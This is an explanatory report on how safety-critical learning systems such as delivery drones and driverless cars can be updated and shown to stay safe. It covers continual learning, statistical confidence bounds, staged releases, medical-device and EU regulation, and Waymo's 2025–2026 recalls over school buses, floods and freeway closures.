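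Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive MPC for Iterative Tasks*, also let the controller learn part of the disturbance. They split the disturbance into random noise with a known limit and a constant offset that is unknown but lies in a known range. After each run, the method discards every offset that the measurements rule out, and the constraints must hold for all that remain.

Suppose the drone's 0.4 metres of wind consists of a steady part of up to 0.3 metres and gusts of up to 0.1, each in either direction. In one step the drone moves 0.25 metres more than commanded, so the steady part must be between 0.15 and 0.3. In another step it moves 0.12 metres more than commanded, which narrows the range to between 0.15 and 0.22. If the drone now compensates for the middle of that range, it has to leave room for an error of only 0.135 metres per step.

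The drone begins with wide margins and narrows them as it learns, whereas the adaptive gain reached stability only after the excursion. However, the designers must state the range of offsets in advance. The method gives some warning if they get it wrong. An unexplained movement of 0.6 metres would rule out every offset in the range, which would mean that at least one assumption is false. The drone could then switch to its fallback.

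### The argument that deployed systems should never stop learning

Some reinforcement-learning researchers want much broader learning after release. In *Position*, Parnian Behdin, Kevin Roice and Golnaz Mesbahi criticise what they call the "train-then-fix" approach, in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain when its performance has dropped too far. They describe four sources of change after deployment, which the delivery drone could meet as follows:

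- The system's own actions change its surroundings. Other aircraft learn to expect the drone and fly differently.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as the seasons or worn motors.
- The goals change. The city introduces a limit on noise at night.
- New combinations of events appear that were not in the training data, such as the draped crane.

Their argument applies to "measurable deployment", which has two conditions. First, the system cannot reach an optimal policy with the capacity, time and data it has. The big world hypothesis implies that this is common, but a program that plays perfect checkers doesn't meet the condition because it has nothing left to learn. Second, the system keeps receiving a reward, a signal of how well it is doing. They argue that under these conditions the best systems will be the ones that keep learning from the reward.

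This argument is persuasive for the best possible learner, but a real learning algorithm can also make a policy worse. Neural networks that train continually may forget old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, or gradually lose the ability to learn. A frozen policy may therefore be better than one that keeps learning, even if the frozen policy isn't optimal.

The paper's main experiment is a "rusting pendulum". A motor must swing a rod upright and hold it there while friction in the joint grows over time. The reward at each step depends on how upright and steady the rod is. One controller learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied it and ran the copy without further learning. With an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the controller that kept learning. With the rusting pendulum, each copy got worse as the friction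 grew, because it had never learned to push hard enough. The controller that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern appeared across 30 runs.

The result is clear, but the baseline was weak. The researchers did not test a policy trained in advance on many levels of friction, or one that estimates the friction and adjusts, as the system of Sanghvi and colleagues could. They note that better tuning might narrow the gap. Rust is also a relatively easy change to handle, because it builds up gradually and affects every step, and the controller can try again after the rod falls over.

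Behdin and colleagues also describe two commercial systems. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect programmers' reactions and release an updated model every one and a half to two hours. One updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft has used a system since 2021 that learns from the results of matching drivers with passengers, and credits it with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft first ran "switchback" experiments, which alternate between the old and new policies and compare the results. Both systems receive plenty of feedback, and their mistakes do little harm because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion and a passenger waits only a few more minutes.

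### Their replies to objections

Behdin and colleagues accept that the periodic retraining companies already do is a form of continual learning. They object to people deciding when and how it happens, because the system may have evidence of a useful change long before its engineers do. They argue that training a policy in advance gives it a good start but is limited to the conditions the training covered. They also see a need for learning in repetitive jobs, since even a robot arm repeating one movement becomes less accurate as its joints wear.

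They concede more when feedback is missing, agreeing that a system with no reward at all has nothing to learn from. A robot vacuum cleaner can get a reward for everything it does in an instrumented factory, but only occasional feedback in a home, and a failing sensor may report a false reward. Their position covers only systems with a reward signal that people can trust.

On safety, they argue that a fixed policy isn't a safe alternative, because it will either deteriorate dangerously or need people to intervene. They recommend monitoring the learner continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready. The point about deterioration is fair for wear and other gradual changes, but needing people to intervene isn't dangerous in itself. Engineers can notice a problem, retrain the policy and test it, which is the slower kind of improvement cycle, and the fleet can fly less or stay on the ground while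 they do this.

### Learning with almost no feedback on crashes

Safety-critical control systems often meet the conditions for measurable deployment in routine operation, but not for their worst accidents. A delivery drone, for example, receives a reward for every parcel it delivers but hardly ever learns from a crash.

Suppose a delivery drone makes two deliveries an hour, earns one point for each, loses 10,000 points in a crash, and crashes once per 100,000 hours. It then learns to fly closer to buildings, which saves 1% of its time but doubles its risk of a crash. Over 100,000 hours, the change gains 2,000 points from extra deliveries but loses 10,000 from an extra crash, on average. A drone that flies this way for 2,000 hours has a 96% chance of not crashing, in which case its rewards will show only the improvement. If 1,000 drones each flew this way for 2,000 hours, their combined data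 would be enough to reveal the mistake, but they would have about 40 crashes instead of 20.

Frequent updates make it harder to find the cause of a crash. If 1,000 drones are always in the air, the fleet has one crash every 100 hours on average. With a new policy every two hours, as at Cursor, there would be about 50 updates between crashes. An update that doubled the risk would probably be followed by many others before the next crash. A system that changes so often is also difficult to approve.

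Behdin and colleagues count "black swans", rare events with very bad outcomes, among the reasons to keep learning, and note that a learner may treat them as impossible. However, learning from a stream of good results can reinforce that mistake. The controller can also forget how to respond to rare events. A drone that learns from its daily flights constantly practises flying in good conditions but almost never practises recovering from a failed motor, so recovery is probably the skill it is most likely to lose.

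Designers can add rewards that occur more often than crashes, such as points for keeping a distance from obstacles. These would discourage the drone from flying too close to buildings it detects, but if its detector missed a crane, the drone would earn full points until it hit the crane.

The drone gets reliable feedback many times a second on some things, such as how strongly its motors respond. Its controller can learn these during flight, with fixed limits such as the cap on the gain and a fallback that learning cannot change. The drone's response to cranes is better improved by retraining on the ground, where engineers can add labels that the drone's own rewards would never provide.

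## Showing that a changed system is still safe enough

Retraining on the ground gives engineers time to test a new version before they release it, but tests reveal little about very rare events. Suppose a driverless car has probability p of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches 3. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, its developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

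fatal crashes per mile < 3/n

Showing that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a figure of 275 million miles from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's figure is lower because it used the slightly higher fatal crash rate of American drivers as its limit. One fatal crash during the test raises the requirement from 300 million to about 474 million miles. Even a car ten times safer than the limit has a 26% chance of at least one fatal crash in 300 million miles.

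A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need six years to finish the test. If their developer replaced the software every month, each version would cover about 4.2 million miles, enough to show only that fatal crashes are rarer than one per 1.4 million miles. Koopman and Wagner expect that repeating full-scale road tests for every periodic update would be too expensive.

### Starting from what the engineers already believe

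Bayesian inference reduces the test mileage needed by counting evidence from before the test, such as design reviews and simulation. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible crash rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. Engineers rarely have enough evidence for a complete prior, and may only be able to say they are 90% confident that the rate is below some figure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only partial statements of this kind. Among all the priors consistent with those statements, the method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

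Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has at most one fatal crash per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than the limit. The worst prior puts 90% on exactly that rate and 10% on a rate just above the limit, because a car that barely misses the limit is the hardest unsafe car to expose. After n miles without a fatal crash,

confidence = 0.9·e^(−εn) / (0.9·e^(−εn) + 0.1·e^(−pn))

where ε is one per 10 billion miles and p is one per 100 million. Confidence reaches 95% after about 75 million miles, a quarter of the classical requirement. But most of that confidence was there before the car drove a mile. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message, stresses that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on what confidence one could have beforehand.

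### How much of the record survives an update

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much worse. But some changes do, so counting every mile driven by the old version as if the new version had driven it would be too generous.

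Their answer is to add one more statement to the prior, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose this is 95%, and the assessor is 90% confident that each version meets the goal of one fatal crash per 10 billion miles. The worst prior then consists of four possibilities:

| Old version | New version | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the goal | Meets the goal | 85% |
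| Just misses the limit | Just misses the limit | 5% |
| Almost perfect | Just misses the limit | 5% |
| Crashes every mile | Meets the goal | 5% |

The last row is absurd, but the assessor's statements allow it. The old version's record changes the balance between the rows, even if the new version has not yet driven at all:

| Miles by the old version without a fatal crash | 0 | 1 | 460 million | 10 billion | 30 billion |
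|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the new version is within the limit | 90% | 89.5% | 94% | 86% | 46% |

The old version's first mile without a fatal crash eliminates the absurd row, which happened to favour the new version. The next few hundred million such miles make it unlikely that both versions miss the limit. After that, more of them reduce confidence that the new version is safe. Thirty billion would be surprising even for a car that exactly met the goal, so the evidence increasingly favours the row in which the old version is almost perfect, and in that row the new version is unsafe.

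Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption. They require that the new version be no worse with probability φ *whatever* the old version's true crash rate. As the old version's record grows without limit, the lowest possible confidence approaches

φ·e^(−εn) / (φ·e^(−εn) + (1 − φ)·e^(−pn))

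where n now counts only the new version's miles. With φ at 95%, the new version starts at 95% confidence and reaches 97.6% after 75 million miles of its own. No amount of driving by the old version can raise the starting point above φ.

The assumption suits some updates much better than others. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed, unless the design is flawed. Retraining a neural network offers no such assurance, because it can change the response to any input. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

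Engineers also need evidence for φ. By the same arithmetic as before, showing that fewer than one update in 20 does harm takes about 59 harmless updates in a row. To confirm that each was harmless, the developer would have to measure its effect on fatal crashes, which the method is meant to avoid. Even if each of 12 monthly updates independently has a 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all 12 are harmless is 54%.

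The same approach can apply evidence from one set of conditions to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

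After fixing the fault that caused a crash, an assessor can either discard the record and start the test again, or keep the record, including the crash, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the record is more conservative. In the classical calculation, which option is more conservative depends on when the crash happens. Starting again requires 300 million miles. Keeping the record leaves 424 million miles to drive after a crash at 50 million, but only 224 million after a crash at 250 million. A cautious assessor could require whichever test is longer.

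### Finding which evidence an update invalidates

Mileage is only part of a safety case. The drone's developer may also have braking tests, detector tests and a proof that the checker always leaves room to stop. New detector weights invalidate the detector tests but not the braking tests, which depend on the motors and the drone's mass. The proof still holds, but only if the new detector's distance errors stay within the limits the proof assumes.

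In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) propose storing each piece of evidence with its version number and the version numbers of everything used to produce it. Software can then flag evidence that relies on an outdated part. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) start from the claims in the safety case and determine which ones the old evidence still supports. When repeating a check takes little effort, engineers can run it again.

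These methods work best when a system has separate parts. If one network turns images directly into motor commands, changing its weights may invalidate almost every earlier test of its behaviour. The old results can still help engineers choose what to test first. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) notes that a stored number can remain informative even when its original guarantee no longer holds.

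### How an update does harm

An update can make a network fail on cases it used to handle correctly. For example, a tiny detector might score each object as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the object is dark and x₂ is 1 if it has a solid texture. It reports an obstacle when the score is above 0.6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it correctly reports a dark tree, which scores 1.0, but a shadow scores 0.7 and causes a false alarm.

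Engineers now train the detector on shadows alone, with a target score of 0. Only w₁ affects a shadow's score, so training reduces w₁ to 0. The false alarms stop, but the tree's score falls to 0.3 and the detector no longer reports the tree. If they train on trees and shadows together, the detector can learn w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which give the right score for both. Mixing old examples with new ones is therefore a common defence against forgetting, though it protects only the skills that the old examples exercise.

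Repeated training can also leave a network less able to learn. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If an update makes one of these units output zero for every training image, small changes to its weights no longer affect the result, so training stops adjusting it. A network with many such units may pass its current tests but struggle to learn later repairs. Restarting each round from the original pretrained model, as Amin and colleagues did with their robots, avoids carrying this damage into the next round but takes more computing time.

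The harm from an update can be hard to see because the average success rate may still improve. Suppose a drone handles 95 of 100 test situations. An update fixes two of its failures but makes it fail in one situation it used to handle, so its success rate rises to 96%. If the fixed failures were late deliveries and the new one is a collision, the update has made the drone more dangerous.

The improvement may also be due to chance. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, at least two of the three changes would be repairs half the time. With 10,000 test situations, 200 repairs against 100 breakages would be convincing evidence that the system had improved on average, but the engineers would still have 100 new failures to examine.

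They can do this only if the log records the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. In the paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. An update that missed four dangers and never intervened unnecessarily would also make four errors. The paper shows that a log without failure types can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously.

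### Regression suites

A regression suite is a stored set of situations that every new version must handle. Engineers usually add each failure after they repair it, so that a later update cannot bring it back unnoticed. The suite protects old repairs well, but it is another list made in advance, and an update can cause a failure in a situation that nobody thought to store. If engineers try many versions and release the first one that passes, that version may also perform better on the suite than in the city.

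A rule that no test may fail can reject a system that is as safe as before, because many robot policies involve some randomness. An unchanged policy that passes each of 1,000 tests with probability 99.9% has a 63% chance of failing at least one. Engineers therefore need to repeat the tests and compare failure rates, with stricter limits for situations that could hurt someone.

When a new version of a driving system is tested by replaying a recorded drive, the other road users can't respond to it. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind may drive through it. A simulator can make that car react, but the result then depends on how well the simulator predicts human drivers.

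### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the new version runs on real machines but does not control them. It receives the same sensor readings as the live version, and engineers record what it would have done. No one is exposed to the new version's decisions. Because the trial takes place in real traffic and weather, it can reveal situations missing from the test suite.

Some of the new version's outputs are easy to check. If it predicts that a pedestrian will cross the road, later images show whether that happened. Its proposed actions are harder to judge, because the car did something else. Salako and Muhammad point out that interventions are similarly hard to judge, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, and the reconstruction depends on a model.

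A silent trial can also hide drift. Suppose the new version would steer the drone 0.1 metres too far to the left at every step and never correct the error. The live version keeps the drone near the centre of its corridor, so the log shows only a series of 0.1-metre differences that look harmless. If the new version were in control, the drone would cross the 2-metre limit after just over 20 steps.

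Engineers usually look first at the moments when the two versions disagree, so they can overlook errors that both versions make, such as missing the same draped crane.

### Staged release and rollback

Eventually the new version has to take control. In a staged release, it starts on a few machines and moves to more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast this expansion can proceed for a new type of vehicle.

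In their simplest model, an assessor starts with probability P that the vehicle will never have a mishap. If it is less reliable than that, its mishap rate is unknown. After a period without mishaps, the chance of getting through a further period k times as long is at least the smallest value of

(P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

where x is the chance that an imperfect vehicle would have got through the first period. The most worrying vehicle is good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to have a mishap soon. With P at 80% and k at 3, this happens when x is about 0.6, and the result is about 90%.

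If 90% confidence is acceptable, one vehicle can run in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. This gives a total of 13 vehicle-months, which justifies another 39, or 4.3 calendar months for the nine vehicles. In another example, at a controlled site such as a mine, the developer runs a small fleet for two years and then starts adding ten vehicles a month. The period covered by the required confidence drops to ten months. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps that period above 15 months.

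An 80% probability of *never* having a mishap is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a mine, but not for a car in a city. Bishop and colleagues use this assumption for city cars only as an approximation during a short early test. A single mishap removes all confidence in it, and they apply it across upgrades only if the developer can show that each upgrade does no harm.

For a routine update, the first stage may be too small to reveal much. Suppose a developer with 10,000 cars puts a new version on 100 of them for two weeks. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the 100 cars together cover about 192,000 miles in that time. If the update introduced a fault that causes a crash once per million miles, the chance of seeing one before full release is only 17%. If the fault also causes 50 near misses for every crash, the engineers can expect about ten near misses, which gives them a much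 better chance of noticing the fault.

The conditions during the first stage matter too. A release that starts in June can't show how the new version handles snow, and cars in one city may not meet the situations that are common in another.

Rollback, or reinstalling the previous version, limits how long a bad update can do harm. It is only possible after somebody has noticed the problem, and it brings back every fault that the update fixed. If the update enabled the drone to recognise festival banners and the banners are still up, both versions may be unsafe there. The fleet may have to avoid those streets until engineers have a third version.

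Controllers that learn while running make rollback harder, because there may be no recent tested version to return to. *A Framework for Certification of Continuous Learning Systems* (O'Shea, 2022), a set of slides from a US Navy laboratory, proposes a monitor that watches the whole system during learning and shuts it down if performance falls beyond recovery. The system uses several networks, each an expert in one range of conditions, and saves inputs that none of them can handle so that it can be retrained on them later. The laboratory had tried it only on images of rotated digits, where a shutdown is harmless. A drone would need a fallback that still works after its learned controller has shut down.

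### Medical devices: approving a plan for change

Regulators can ask for a new approval after every significant change, but this would make frequent repairs slow and expensive. US law offers medical device makers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve such plans. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

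The guidance asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

One such control system is an automated insulin pump, which measures a patient's blood glucose and chooses the next dose. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain the glucose predictor on new data every six months, provided each new version meets the plan's separate error limits for adults and children. If a new version improves on average but gets worse for children and exceeds their limit, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Adapting the pump to a disease outside its intended use would need a new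 submission.

Planning a change in advance works well when engineers know what kind of change they will need. A plan can prepare them to retrain the system, but an out-of-distribution situation may call for something else, such as a new sensor.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, or to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

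Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if the delivery drone wrongly learns that a street is dangerous, it will stop flying there and never collect the recordings that could correct the mistake.

However, most of the Act does not apply directly to drones, cars and some other products that already have their own EU safety laws. Instead, the EU must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Those requirements include Article 15 but not Article 43, so the exemption for changes fixed in advance does not automatically apply to these products.

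Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for high-risk AI apply from 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text for the dates that apply to them.

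### Aviation: learned systems and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training is finished before use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in operation. Engineers can assess a learned system before it flies and treat each retrained version as a design change, but they must keep assessing a learning system during flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that engineers train beforehand and freeze at approval. Both documents are guidance, so neither has a date from which compliance is compulsory.

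Bishop and colleagues report that in aviation, a catastrophic failure must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this statistically would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a century for 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Western aviation regulators therefore accept evidence of a rigorous development process for software instead of requiring statistical proof. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both, but usually for systems with less extreme targets, because a power station has several layers of protection.

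Approval based on the development process is poorly suited to a controller that changes itself in flight, because part of its development happens after approval. The fixed limits and fallbacks used in adaptive control can help, since engineers can at least verify those beforehand.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case that developers update with information from operation. It puts more weight on what happens after release than traditional practice in the car industry, which presumes that a vehicle is safe when series production begins and treats a defect found later as a failure of development or manufacturing (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

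They do this through safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. Some count harm, such as crashes, while others give earlier warning. If the drone's safety case claims that the detector finds obstacles at least 30 metres away, an indicator could count how often it first detects one closer than that. A rise after an update would show that the claim no longer holds, possibly long before a crash.

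Koopman and Wagner base an approach to release on such indicators. Before release, the developer must have good evidence that the vehicle will be acceptably safe, but does not need the 300 million miles of driving that would make this nearly certain. In return, the developer commits to investigating every incident and near miss and fixing the causes. Koopman and Wagner warn against lowering the initial standard on the grounds that updates will fix the bugs.

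The approach makes sense because only a deployed fleet can drive the miles needed for certainty. But it exposes the public to the remaining uncertainty and depends heavily on the developer's honesty. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 gives the author of the safety case freedom to define what "safe" means. Indicators also miss some failures. The drone's 30-metre indicator would count a crane that the detector recognised late, but not one that it never recognised.

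### Whether to freeze the system or keep changing it

Developers who favour fixed systems can test one version at length, list its weaknesses and keep using the evidence. Those who favour continual change reply that the evidence goes out of date as the world changes. *Position* describes a sawtooth pattern in which performance falls until engineers retrain the system, then starts falling again. The paper recommends treating saved models as evolving rather than as separate versions. That would suit a controller that learns all the time, but it conflicts with every method above that ties evidence to a particular version.

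Which side is right for a given system depends on how quickly its surroundings change, how often updates do harm, and how soon engineers notice. Suppose a frozen drone's risk of a crash grows by 2% a month as the city changes, and that each update removes this growth but has a 5% chance of doubling the risk. The average risk over a year, compared with the risk at the start, is then:

| | Update every month | Update once a year |
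|---|---|---|
| Engineers correct a bad update after a month | 6% higher | 13% higher |
| Nobody notices a bad update during the year | 41% higher | 19% higher |

Monthly updates are better than yearly ones if engineers find bad updates quickly, and much worse if they don't. If the risk from a frozen system grew by only 0.5% a month, yearly updates would be better in both rows.

A month may be enough to detect a fault that causes frequent near misses, but one that only doubles the rate of very rare crashes may take years to detect, even with a large fleet. Engineers can therefore update the drone's route predictions often, since errors there show up within days, and change its checker and its emergency landing rarely, after much longer tests.

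## What driverless cars met on the road in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, has left an unusually full public record of the improvement cycle. It owns its cars, monitors them and updates their software remotely. It must also report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Such a report starts a recall. The cars do not have to return to a garage if new software can fix the problem, but Waymo must still state what went wrong and what it changed.

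Waymo both prepares its cars before release and improves them after deployment. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned "Critic" that searches driving logs for problematic scenarios and turns them into training signals and test sets. Waymo (2026) adds that nobody can find every edge case on the road, so the company also uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

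### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature came into conflict with the stopping rule after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove past the bus to get out of its way.

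The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued with the stop arm still out. Waymo's field monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known case. In October its engineers found out why the cars were passing more school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the federal investigation that opened on 17 October.

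Waymo sent out a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November, so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of its way. In December it formally recalled 3,067 cars, all of which already had the repair. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo disagreed. There was no interim restriction. In December, the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

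Austin is a good place to check that because all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras. In a letter of 20 November, the district counted 19 violations, five of them after 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, since some cars didn't have it until 17 November. But the total had reached 24 by mid-January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after every affected car had the new software. The pace fell from about six a month to fewer than three, partly because of the winter holiday. The drop fits Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but its cars were still passing school buses illegally.

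The district also tried to help Waymo collect training data. In early December it provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo said the session was to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

It isn't surprising that the session didn't end the problem. A network can learn from car-park recordings what the lights look like on different buses, but the recordings contain little of the traffic in which a car has to decide whether to stay stopped. Waymo had told NHTSA that the fault lay in that decision. If so, more examples of lights might not have fixed it.

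The violation of 12 January had yet another cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

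Waymo's November repair addressed cases where the software determines that the car is in the way, whereas this car's software was apparently uncertain about the lights and the car then received bad advice. If surprises count as one kind only when a single repair fixes them, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because of at least two kinds of surprise.

The August release may not be the only cause. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show no visible stop, or even slowing, so the explanation that cars set off again too early doesn't fit them. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the release did not cause them all.

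Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

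Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it had halved the weekly rate, because only eight weeks separated the first known case from the completed repair, while the school year continued for about six months afterwards. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Still, a successful repair should have left almost no incidents. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holiday, and a car that passes a bus that has no camera may never get a ticket.

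### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was in the car's response rather than its detection, because slowing down is not a safe fallback at the edge of deep water.

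Waymo restricted the fleet the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. In May it filed a recall of 3,791 cars. The final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA required an amended report describing it.

The restriction changed where and when the cars drove but not how they responded to water, so it depended on somebody predicting the flood. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Avoiding a whole region in bad weather is crude, but it works even if nobody knows which street will flood.

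### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway driving is the clearest example of a failure that came back after a repair. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for planned ramp closures and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

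On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the cars might have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. One passenger told CBS News that during a ride in May the car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again and later recalled 3,871 of them. From 16 June it installed software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

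In its November recall report, Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101. The next day another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains the second manoeuvre, a traffic break. Patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, often to give crews time to clear the road ahead. Hogan found it confusing the first time, but could tell that drivers were meant to stay behind the police.

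California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The department said the November incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective action taken after May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars. At the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways, and it was still testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

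Waymo's report on the June recall, dated 2 July, describes 13 entries in the five and a half weeks from 11 April to 18 May. The November recall covers 11 incidents in just under six weeks. The two reports may count incidents differently, and the rates per mile cannot be compared without the freeway mileage for each period. The failure continued after the June software was installed, so the software at best made it less common.

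Many of these failures happened on just four days, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. A person who misreads a closure usually makes one mistake, but Waymo's cars share their software, so several can make the same mistake at the same closure before any engineer has looked at the first recording. Retraining is far too slow to prevent this. A shared map could prevent it if the company blocked the lane for the whole fleet within minutes of the first car having trouble.

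### Officers directing traffic

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an intersection because a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

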